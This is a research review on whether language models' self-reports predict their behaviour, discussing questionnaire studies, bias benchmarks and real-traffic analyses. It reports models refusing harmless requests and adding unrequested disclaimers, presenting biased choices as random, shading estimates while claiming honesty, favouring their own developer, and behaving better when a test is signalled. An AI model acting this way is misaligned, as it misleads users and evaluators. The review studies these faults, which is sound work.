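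There may have been little order to predict, however. Even on dilemmas that split people evenly, repeated answers from one model agreed more than 90% of the time on average. Single answers from ten models of different families agreed at least 83% of the time. When models resemble each other, correlations shrink. If $r$ is the correlation in a varied group and $u$ is the spread of self-ratings in a narrower group, as a fraction of the original spread, the correlation in the narrower group is

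$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

If the correlation $r$ is 0.6 and the spread of stated values is halved, the correlation falls to $r'$ = 0.35, assuming the underlying relationship stays the same. A weak correlation among today's assistants could therefore mean that they describe themselves too similarly for a ranking to be useful. Whatever the cause, a weak correlation makes the ranking of little use to the hospital.

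The prompt also made the advice less natural by limiting replies to two sentences and forbidding models from recommending both actions. Without that instruction, most models frequently answered that either option was possible, so an ordinary user would often see that answer.

### A questionnaire written for language models

These tests may fail because words such as "impulsive" describe people and don't fit the ways models differ. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with 300 new items about known model habits, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The 25 models came from 17 developers and included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered every item 30 times.

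A factor analysis, which looks for items whose answers rise and fall together, produced five traits. They were excellent by the usual internal checks. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for each trait, and the same five appeared in both halves of the data.

Contreras measured behaviour by giving every model 20 ordinary-looking requests, five times each. Human raters scored 300 of the 2,500 responses on the same five traits. Three language models scored all 2,500 on those traits, except that each skipped responses from its own developer's models. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

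| Trait | A high scorer… | Self-report and human ratings | Human ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapts, structures, engages | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | stays in scope, withholds judgment | -0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | refuses ambiguous requests | -0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | is original and opinionated | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.53 |
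| Average | | 0.09 | 0.51 |

People and model judges largely agreed about how the models behaved, so the differences between models were real. The models' self-reports mostly failed to predict them. Human raters measured guardedness, the trait the hospital cares about, more reliably than any other trait, yet its correlation with self-report is slightly negative. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but the raters placed it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick also described itself as less guarded than average, but the raters found it much more guarded.

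Self-reported verbosity is the partial exception. Its correlation with human ratings is 0.40, or 0.71 after correcting for noise in both measures. But it barely correlates with the number of words a model writes (r = 0.12, 95% interval -0.23 to 0.47). Word count may be the wrong comparison, because the self-report items describe preambles and unrequested offers, and a model can write a long answer without either. The correlation with the number of offers is higher, at 0.35, though its interval only just excludes zero.

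The choice of judge can also create a false success. On responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the scores from model judges but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. A developer who checked the questionnaire against model judges alone would have concluded that it worked. (The difference between the two correlations is significant at p = 0.04, but it is the result of a single test with no correction for the other traits.)

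Contreras concludes that the gap between models' self-reports and their behaviour comes from the self-reports, not from borrowed human concepts. That seems right for these ratings, but the answer format could still be the cause. The questionnaire also included scenarios with four possible actions, and models' ranking on those was unrelated to their ranking on the ratings (average r = -0.07). A model's self-report therefore depends on the question format. The behavioural evidence is also limited, with only four requests testing each trait.

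### What a panel of 25 models can settle

All three studies depend on correlations across a few models. To see how uncertain such a correlation is, statisticians apply the Fisher transformation to a correlation $r$ from $n$ models:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad SE = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

The 95% interval is $z$ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, converted back into correlations. For $r$ = 0.3, $z$ is 0.31. With 12 models the standard error is 0.33, so the interval for $z$ runs from -0.34 to 0.96, which converts to an interval for $r$ from -0.33 to 0.75.

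| Models | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.3 | Smallest correlation distinguishable from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | -0.33 to 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 16 | -0.23 to 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 25 | -0.11 to 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.02 to 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.11 to 0.47 | 0.20 |

With 12 models, an observed correlation of 0.3 could come from a questionnaire that predicts behaviour well or from one that ranks models somewhat backwards. Even with 25 models, it could reflect a useful relationship or none. Contreras estimates that a study would need about 50 models to have an 80% chance of confirming a true correlation of 0.40, the value he found for verbosity.

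Encouraging results are just as uncertain. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* takes a correlation of 0.47 between the sexism and racism tests as a sign that the tests relate to each other in models as they do in people. With only 17 models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about -0.01 to 0.78.

Averaging over the five traits in Contreras's study gives the firmest negative result of the three studies. The average correlation between self-report and human ratings has an interval from -0.07 to 0.18, which rules out a moderate average relationship. One trait could still have a decent correlation.

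The calculation also wrongly assumes that the models are independent. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so three Claude models provide less evidence than three models from different companies. If models from the same developer were identical, Contreras's panel would contain only 17 separate cases, and the interval for a correlation of 0.3 would widen to between -0.21 and 0.68. The 16 models in the sexism and racism comparison come from only four developers (Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba). Counting each developer once would widen that comparison's interval to cover almost every possible correlation. The models are somewhere between fully independent and identical, but nobody has measured where.

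Contreras checked for this by leaving out one developer's models at a time. None of his conclusions about self-report and behaviour changed. But the definition of verbosity, the one trait that showed promise, depends heavily on OpenAI's four models. Without them, the similarity between the new grouping of verbosity items and the original fell to 0.61, where 0.95 counts as equivalent.

Researchers also can't add models as easily as they could add human respondents, because the number of developers is limited and another version of a model already in the panel adds little information.

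### Descriptions that fit every model

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) instead asked models to predict how often they would misbehave in different situations. They used nine behavioural evaluations and nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and ran those three with and without reasoning.

One evaluation measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The rate differs by school subject, so accurate self-predictions would identify the subjects where it is highest. When Llama 3.3 70B was given a description of the test, it predicted 0% for every subject. The correlations below are calculated across situations within each model, then averaged over models and evaluations.

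| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, shown the exact items | 0.28 |
| Average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

Seeing the test items helps a model predict behaviour, but being asked about itself does not. The average of other models' self-descriptions predicted a model's behaviour better than its own self-description did (0.35 against 0.24), but this comparison is a little unfair because averaging cancels out errors. The difference almost disappears when single models are compared. A model's answers correlated with its own behaviour at 0.27 and with other models' behaviour at 0.25.

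Blandfort and Pawar infer that models' self-descriptions reflect AI assistants in general, presumably because they draw on training text about assistants. They didn't test whether self-descriptions rank models correctly. Still, a description that fits every assistant about equally well does little to help a buyer choose between two of them.

A model can only reveal something about itself where it differs from other models. To estimate how much there was to know, the researchers compared $r_{\text{pool}}$, the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average of the others, with $c$, the highest correlation that noise allows:

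$$\text{model-specific share} = 1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

If other models' behaviour predicts a model's behaviour at 0.6 and noise limits any prediction to 0.8, the share left for self-knowledge to explain is 0.44. This share was about 0.04 on a test of ability, because the models found the same subjects hard, and up to 0.97 on tasks in which an agent must follow a company's policies. A model's failure to show self-knowledge is therefore weak evidence that it lacks it on the ability test, and stronger evidence on the agent tasks. But in the agent tasks the models saw only the opening situation, and anyone would struggle to forecast a long interaction from that.

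The one consistent effect of self-description was to make the forecasts more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted a rate 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. If this bias were equal across models, it would not change their ranking, but a buyer who took the forecasts at face value would still underestimate the harm.

### Evidence that stated preferences carry over

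Blandfort and Pawar cite five studies in which stated preferences or values did predict behaviour in particular settings. The five include work by Mazeika and colleagues on whose lives GPT-4o would save, and the UK AI Security Institute's *When do LLM preferences predict downstream behavior?* Blandfort and Pawar object that this research lacks a baseline that predicts behaviour without consulting the model. If nearly all assistants say they would rather help a charity than a tobacco company, and nearly all do, their statements match their behaviour, but we learn nothing about any one assistant in particular.

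That objection matters less to somebody who only wants a forecast. Self-description also had some predictive value in Blandfort and Pawar's data. After they accounted for how other models behave, the forecasts based on exact test items still had a correlation of 0.12 with behaviour, and it was positive in 52 of 87 combinations of model and evaluation. Contreras found a similarly weak correlation for verbosity. Across his 20 requests, taken separately, the correlation between self-report and ratings averaged 0.22 and was positive for 13 of them (p = 0.008). Both effects are small, but they are unlikely to be pure noise.

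Few of the strongest figures in this literature measure whether stated values predict behaviour. Contreras describes research by Serapio-García and colleagues on 18 models, in which the largest models' trait scores correlated at about 0.80 to 0.90 with established human measures, which shows agreement between tests. The same research found that persona prompts changed the models' later writing in the expected direction, which is evidence of the effect of an instruction. Neither result shows that models keep the same ranking when nobody gives them a persona.

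Researchers disagree partly about what counts as behaviour. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) criticise one earlier comparison of the two for using hypothetical cases on both sides. It compared a general question about sacrificing one life to save five with a story in which the model controls a trolley, but a model has no reason to treat the trolley as real. In their own experiments, 20 models chose between two tasks and then had to do the one they chose.

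The models had clear preferences. They strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, by 310 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. The chance of choosing an option that is $\Delta$ points ahead is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

so 310 points mean that a model would choose the more comfortable question about 86% of the time, other things being equal. Someone who asked the same models whether they value honesty would probably not have guessed this, although the study didn't ask them.

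The models also had similar preferences among ten types of question, with rankings that correlated at 0.79 for a typical pair of models. This supports the idea that differences between models are often too small for a questionnaire to detect. Agreement was lower on occupational tasks, around 0.5 to 0.6, which leaves larger differences between models to predict.

Ordinary users don't ask a model to choose between two requests. These preferences would affect users only if a model put less effort into work it tends to avoid or steered the conversation elsewhere, and Wang and colleagues didn't measure either.

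### Preferences in answers that should be neutral

A model's preferences could affect users through its answers to factual questions. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) uses its title phrase for cases where a model's values influence an answer against the user's wishes. The paper's tasks come in matched versions that differ only in a detail that shouldn't affect the answer.

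The most direct test of stated preferences involves leisure activities. The researchers first asked models which activities they preferred. In a separate conversation, a user who couldn't decide between two activities asked the model to pick one at random. GPT and Gemini models and some Claude models more often picked the activity they had said they preferred. The bias remained when the models had a clock they could have used to choose randomly. Most replies still presented the pick as random.

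So a stated preference can predict what a model does in another conversation, even when the user asks for a random choice, which should leave no room for preferences. But a random choice is a favourable case for transfer, because the request gives the model no reason to pick either activity and even a slight leaning can show. A request for a wedding speech comes with names, a tone and an audience, all of which may matter more than the model's leanings. The correlation is also across activities within one model, so it doesn't show that a model with a stronger stated liking for hiking than another model will recommend hiking more often.

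In the donation task, a user asks for an estimate, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user adds that a bet with a friend will send money to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models shifted their estimates towards the good cause. In one example, an estimate of up to 40 million would help the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million, revised its estimate several times while insisting it was being honest, and settled on 36 million.

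This is good evidence that values affect answers, but weaker evidence that statements about values predict answers, because the researchers inferred the values from the estimates themselves. They did the same when Claude models put the risk of an AI crash lower for a user considering investing in Anthropic than for one considering OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias towards their own developer, which could mean that they have no such preference or that they keep it out of their answers. Betley and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results, partly because they developed most of the tasks on Claude models and so probably selected tasks on which Claude does badly.

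Some of the tasks are artificial, such as betting on giraffe spots, but people do ask models about investments, and companies do use coding agents to grade text. In the grading task, agents gave higher scores to responses labelled as the work of a more capable model, although one model had written them all. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but not in OpenAI's Codex. A benchmark that included this instruction would therefore miss the bias in Claude Code but still detect it in Codex.

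A note saying that the prompt is a test also reduces the bias in the donation task. Models may behave better when they know somebody is checking, as they do on personality questionnaires they recognise. If so, a benchmark that looks like a test will underestimate the bias that users get. But the note also implies that nobody will donate anything, which removes the reason to bias the estimate. To separate these explanations, researchers could tell the model that the bet is hypothetical without mentioning a test, or say that it is a test and that the donation is real.

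## Evaluations built from real user requests

Most of the behavioural tests so far use requests that researchers wrote themselves. Several teams have instead started from what people really typed into chatbots. That makes the prompts more realistic, but it doesn't show whether a questionnaire would have predicted the answers. (Value Portrait also began with real messages, though its models judged prepared answers.)

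### From chat logs to 2.49 million prompts

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026), in *IssueBench*, measured which side language models take when people ask for help with writing about political issues. The team built its prompts in five steps:

1. They pooled the opening messages from five collections of chatbot conversations, 1.77 million in all.
2. They removed messages that were not in English, very short or long, or about programming, which left 408,100. GPT-4 classed 32,100 of these as political.
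3. Software grouped similar messages into 396 clusters. The researchers discarded spam and other unusable clusters and wrote one issue for each of the rest, such as "the legalization of marijuana". This gave 212 issues, each in a neutral, a positive and a negative version.
4. GPT-4 picked out 8,700 political messages that asked for help with writing. Four graduate students replaced the topic with a blank and kept the original spelling, as in "write me a poeem about". They ended up with 3,916 different templates.
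5. The team combined every issue, version and template: 212 × 3 × 3,916 = 2,490,576 prompts.

*IssueBench* uses real issues and mostly real wording, but most of its combinations of the two are artificial. For example, probably no user has asked for a chaotic rap about the reduction of carbon emissions. The students also deleted anything that gave a request a slant. The "poeem" template comes from a request for a positive poem about Donald Trump's indictment, but its neutral version doesn't ask for a positive poem. Every issue also counts equally, although the clusters ranged from 15 to 540 messages. *IssueBench* therefore estimates how a model treats an issue, but it can't be used to estimate how often users get slanted answers.

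Templates may not be the best way to get realistic prompts. *Templated or fully Synthetic?* (2026) extends *IssueBench* beyond writing assistance and reports that raters found prompts written entirely by a language model as realistic as real ones. These prompts also gave more accurate estimates of a model's stance than templates did. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models*, likewise found that synthetic data reproduced the patterns of bias in natural text. Researchers still need real requests to check such claims, but they may not need millions of them.

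### Default stances and how stable they are

Röttger and colleagues tested eight models in November 2024, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, and added Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-v3 in July 2025. Newer models have since replaced all ten. The team used 1,000 of the templates to save computing time. Llama 3.1 70B coded each answer as a refusal or as one of five stances on the issue: only for, mostly for, neutral or balanced, mostly against, or only against.

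The lead author checked 900 of these codes by hand. The software confused "for" with "against" in only 5 of the 712 answers that took a side. Errors involving neutrality were more common: it coded 34 of 157 neutral answers (22%) as taking a side, and 34 of the 712 one-sided answers (5%) as neutral. These two errors cancel in this sample, but two-thirds of the sample came from prompts that asked for a side. Neutral prompts should produce a larger share of neutral answers, so on those prompts the software probably slightly overstates how often models take a side.

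An issue counts as having a clear stance if at least half of a model's answers get the same code. The table gives the number of issues for GPT-4o-mini.

| Version of the issue | Only or mostly for | Neutral | Only or mostly against | Refusal | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 67 | 69 | 44 | 0 | 32 |
| Positive ("being good") | 167 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 33 |
| Negative ("being bad") | 0 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 15 |

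With neutral prompts, GPT-4o-mini took a consistent side on 111 of the 212 issues. Some of these are hardly controversial, since 25 of the issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies. But the model also consistently wrote in favour of gender-inclusive language, on which Americans are divided. Its texts on the ethics of abortion, however, were nearly always balanced.

Using 250 templates instead of 1,000 barely changed the models' stances, whereas survey scores could shift a lot when only the order of the answer options changed. But averaging over hundreds of wordings would make any measure more stable. A model can also pass the 50% threshold and still take a different stance in nearly half its answers, and the team didn't examine whether stances differ between essays and raps.

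The default stance also helps predict how models respond when the user asks for a side. Across issues, the more often models wrote only in favour by default, the less often they wrote only against when told to (r = -0.58). This correlation links two kinds of prompt, but both ask for free text.

### How similar the models are

To compare two models, the researchers took the share of answers with each code, $p_i$ for one model and $q_i$ for the other, and calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical shares and 1 for no overlap. With $m_i$ as the average of $p_i$ and $q_i$, it is

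$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

Averaged over issues, the divergence was below 0.03 for every pair of models, and below 0.01 for models from the same family. The paper describes a divergence below 0.03 as extremely high similarity, which seems too strong. Suppose one model writes for an issue 60% of the time and against it 40%, and another does the reverse. Their divergence is 0.029. An average just below 0.03 is therefore compatible with 20-point differences on every issue, enough to reverse the majority on a closely divided one.

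The models differed most on China's political system and on internet restrictions in China. Qwen and DeepSeek, both developed in China, often wrote favourably about the political system and almost never negatively. The differences on most of the other issues were much smaller, so the models' ranking on those issues would be harder to predict from a questionnaire.

The researchers also compared the models with American voters on 20 issues, using answers from visitors to the website iSideWith. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 issues. On 8 issues they were more extreme than either party's voters, but this result is hard to interpret because a group's score reflects disagreement between people, while a single writer with mild views who produced a thousand texts could easily score close to the maximum. The visitors also chose to take part, and 20 issues may not represent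 American politics.

### Standard bias tests against longer tasks

*IssueBench* has no closed version, so it can't show whether a simpler test would have done as well. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, made that comparison for gender and occupation. The standard test gives a model an occupation followed by "is" and adds up the probabilities that the next word is male (such as "he") or female (such as "she"). In the longer tasks, which use the same 40 occupations, the model writes a profile of a fictional product user, a short paragraph for people learning English, or a bedtime story about a child who grows up to be, say, an accountant. Software classed each text as male or female by its pronouns.

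The team calculated three measures for every test. For $O$ occupations, with $p_m$ and $p_f$ as the male and female shares, and $p_s$ and $p_a$ as the shares that match or contradict the occupation's stereotype,

$$\text{neutrality} = \frac{1}{O}\sum |p_m - p_f|, \quad \text{skew} = \frac{1}{O}\sum (p_m - p_f), \quad \text{stereotype} = \frac{1}{O}\sum (p_s - p_a)$$

A model that portrays 90% of plumbers as male and 90% of nurses as female scores 0.8 on neutrality, 0 on skew and 0.8 on stereotype. If it portrays 90% of both groups as female, it scores 0.8 on neutrality, -0.8 on skew and 0 on stereotype. The table shows the rank correlations between the standard test and the longer tasks.

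| Task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | -0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | -0.25 | 0.54 | -0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | -0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. Someone using the standard test to choose among three sizes of Llama 2 would have picked the 13B model on all three measures. That model was the least biased in three of the nine comparisons on longer texts, the same number expected from choosing at random.

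These correlations come from only seven models, all long out of date. With seven, a correlation has to reach about 0.75 before it is distinguishable from zero, so the standard test could have some predictive value that the study was too small to detect. The clearer problem is that the three longer tasks hardly agreed with each other. Their rank correlations, from nine models, were 0.04, 0.06 and 0.18. If $k$ tasks have an average correlation of $\bar r$ with one another, the highest average correlation that any test can have with them is

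$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}{k}}$$

If the correlations between three tasks average 0.094, no single test can have an average correlation with them above 0.63. Even a perfectly designed test of "gender bias" would have been a mediocre guide to these tasks, because the models didn't have one general level of gender bias for it to measure. Lum and colleagues recommend testing each use separately, so a publisher of children's books would test stories.

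The failure may be partly due to the standard test being unreliable. In a check on the Llama 2 models, results varied more between ten wordings of the standard test than between ten wordings of a longer task. The longer tasks also have limits. The researchers based them on uses described in the press, wrote the prompts themselves, and warn that nobody has validated the tasks for practical decisions.

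### Values in real conversations

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) uses real conversations instead of imitations of user requests. The researchers work at Anthropic, which develops Claude, and randomly sampled 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025. About 91% were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old.

Claude models first removed conversations that were mainly factual, leaving 308,210. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values in each one. A value was any consideration about what is good or important that seemed to shape Claude's answer, whether Claude stated it or not. For example, if a user complains that a job doesn't match its description and Claude suggests reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". This produced 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness (23.4% of these conversations),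 professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%).

These values are very different from those in Schwartz's questionnaire. Huang and colleagues found an equivalent for each of Schwartz's ten, but when a model rates tradition or hedonism, it is rating a value that seldom came up in Claude's work.

Other values depended on the task. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice, "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events and "human agency" in conversations about the ethics of technology. The team measured such links by comparing the observed count $O$ with the count $E$ expected if value and task were unrelated:

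$$r = \frac{O - E}{\sqrt{E\,(1 - p_{\text{value}})(1 - p_{\text{task}})}}$$

Here $p_{\text{value}}$ and $p_{\text{task}}$ are the overall shares of the value and the task, and scores above 4.33 counted as significant. With so much data, a value can be strongly linked to a task and still be rare in it. Suppose a value and a task each appear in 1% of 300,000 conversations. By chance, 30 conversations would have both. If 60 do, the score is 5.5, yet 98% of the conversations about that task don't show the value.

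To protect privacy, no researcher read the sampled conversations, and the system dropped any label that came from only one or a few conversations. The results therefore omit rare behaviour, and outsiders can't recode the data. Human reviewers judged the extracted values accurate 98.8% of the time, which mainly shows that few labels were false. An accurate label can still be uninformative, since "helpfulness" fits nearly any competent answer. The figure also doesn't measure what Claude overlooked or whether another model would have chosen the same labels. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may tend to see helpfulness in answers like its own.

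Small changes in definition also affect the results. One coding step found that users had expressed values in 45% of the conversations, and another found values to respond to in 64%. The first counted only explicit statements, which probably explains most of the gap.

The study describes ordinary use better than any test prompt could, but nobody gave the same Claude models a questionnaire to see whether their answers would have predicted these results. The study also covers only one developer's models, so it can't show how Claude compares with its competitors.

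### A biased fifth of a small share

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports results for both test prompts and real traffic. The test has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking scored the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults, such as presenting political opinions as the model's own or covering only one side. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. In a sample of production traffic, under 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias.

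The two results don't measure the same thing. The first is a severity score on prompts that OpenAI partly designed to provoke bias, and the second is a share of everything people ask, including recipes and code. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a chatbot answers a million requests, 1% of them are political, and 20% of the political answers are biased:

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.20 = 2{,}000$$

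If no other answers are politically biased, the rate of biased answers is 20% for political requests and 0.2% for all requests. The first figure is relevant to someone asking about an election, while a regulator who wants to know how many biased answers reach the public needs the second figure and the volume of traffic, because 0.2% of 100 million daily requests is 200,000 answers a day. The second figure also changes with the audience. If a newspaper put the same model on its website and half the questions there were political, 10% of all answers would be biased.

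OpenAI doesn't say what share of its traffic is political. If it is 1%, the 0.01% figure means that fewer than 1% of political answers showed bias, but if it is 0.1%, the rate could be almost 10%. Estimates of the share also depend on who classifies the messages. In the *IssueBench* logs, GPT-4 classed 8% of the filtered messages as political, while two people who read a random thousand classed 15.5% as relevant or borderline.

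OpenAI says its models showed little or no bias on neutral and slightly slanted questions, which it describes as typical of ChatGPT use. This result seems to conflict with the one-sided essays in *IssueBench*, but OpenAI tested different models, mostly asked questions, and used a rubric that defines bias differently from *IssueBench*'s codes. OpenAI also used one of its own models to grade the answers, began with American English, and left out answers that rely on web search.

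### What a realistic prompt leaves out

An API is the interface through which software sends requests to a model. A researcher who uses one usually sends a single message and gets a single answer. The same message in an app may come with much more:

- The app may add a system prompt, and users may have added their own. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes ChatGPT settings for tone and standing instructions.
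- An assistant with memory may know that the woman in Cairo asked for Ramadan recipes last month, and an assistant with access to her location may know that she is in Egypt.
- She may reply to the first draft of her sister's wedding speech with "make it more traditional". *IssueBench* covers only opening messages, so it would record the first draft and miss the one she reads out.

These additions could strengthen or remove a default, and a test without them can't show which. When researchers write conversations with cultural cues, they supply only the missing context they thought of.

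Public logs also come from people who aren't typical users. Two of the five collections behind *IssueBench* came from websites that offered free access to models, and one came from users of a browser plugin for sharing ChatGPT conversations. These people are probably more interested in AI than most. Of the 396 clusters, 94 were spam from a single source.

An unrepresentative mix of users can distort an average even when each answer is typical. Suppose students get a slanted answer to 30% of their political requests and everyone else to 10%. If students send 80% of the requests in a log, the rate in the log is 26%. If they send 20% of the requests in real traffic, the true rate is 14%. Researchers can reweight the groups, but only if they know who sent each message and how common each group is among all users. Companies know more about this, but outsiders have to trust what they publish.

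### A test of transfer

To find out whether cultural benchmarks predict ordinary behaviour, a study would have to measure the same models on the same topics in several ways. It could use 40 topics and five countries, and choose details that readers can identify reliably, such as whether a wedding speech contains a blessing. Every topic would appear in four versions:

| | Country named | Country implied |
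|---|---|---|
| Closed | The user says she lives in Egypt and asks whether the speech should include a blessing, yes or no | The user mentions paying for the hall in Egyptian pounds and asks the same yes-or-no question |
| Open-ended | The user says she lives in Egypt and asks for the speech | The user mentions the Egyptian pounds and asks for the speech |

The ordinary requests would come from a separate source, ideally people in the five countries who agree to share messages they have already sent. The researchers shouldn't see these messages while they write the test. Every model would answer the same messages, because in real traffic different kinds of people choose different models. This works only for opening messages, since a user's second message responds to one model's reply. A developer could check on its own traffic whether the results also hold with memory and longer conversations.

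The team would publish its prediction before anyone collects the answers to the ordinary requests. For example, it might predict that models with more "yes" answers in the closed test will include more blessings, with a rank correlation of at least 0.5. With 50 models, an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval from about 0.26 to 0.68, assuming the models are independent. The team should also predict the level, such as the share of Egyptian speeches with a blessing, to within ten percentage points. The test should predict each model's behaviour more accurately than a simple baseline that uses the average of the other models.

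Comparing the four versions would help explain any failure to predict the ordinary answers. If both open-ended versions predict those answers and both closed ones don't, the answer format caused the failure. If the versions that name the country do worse than those that imply it, naming the country is the problem. If none of the versions works, the researchers should split the ordinary requests in half and check whether both halves produce a similar ranking of the models. If they don't, the ordinary requests gave no stable ranking to predict.

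With ten wordings of each version, each model would produce 8,000 test answers. Adding answers to 2,000 ordinary requests brings the total for 50 models to 500,000, about a fiftieth of the 25.8 million that *IssueBench* generated. Coding the answers would be harder than generating them, because people from each country would have to check the software's codes on a sample from every model, without knowing which model wrote which answer.
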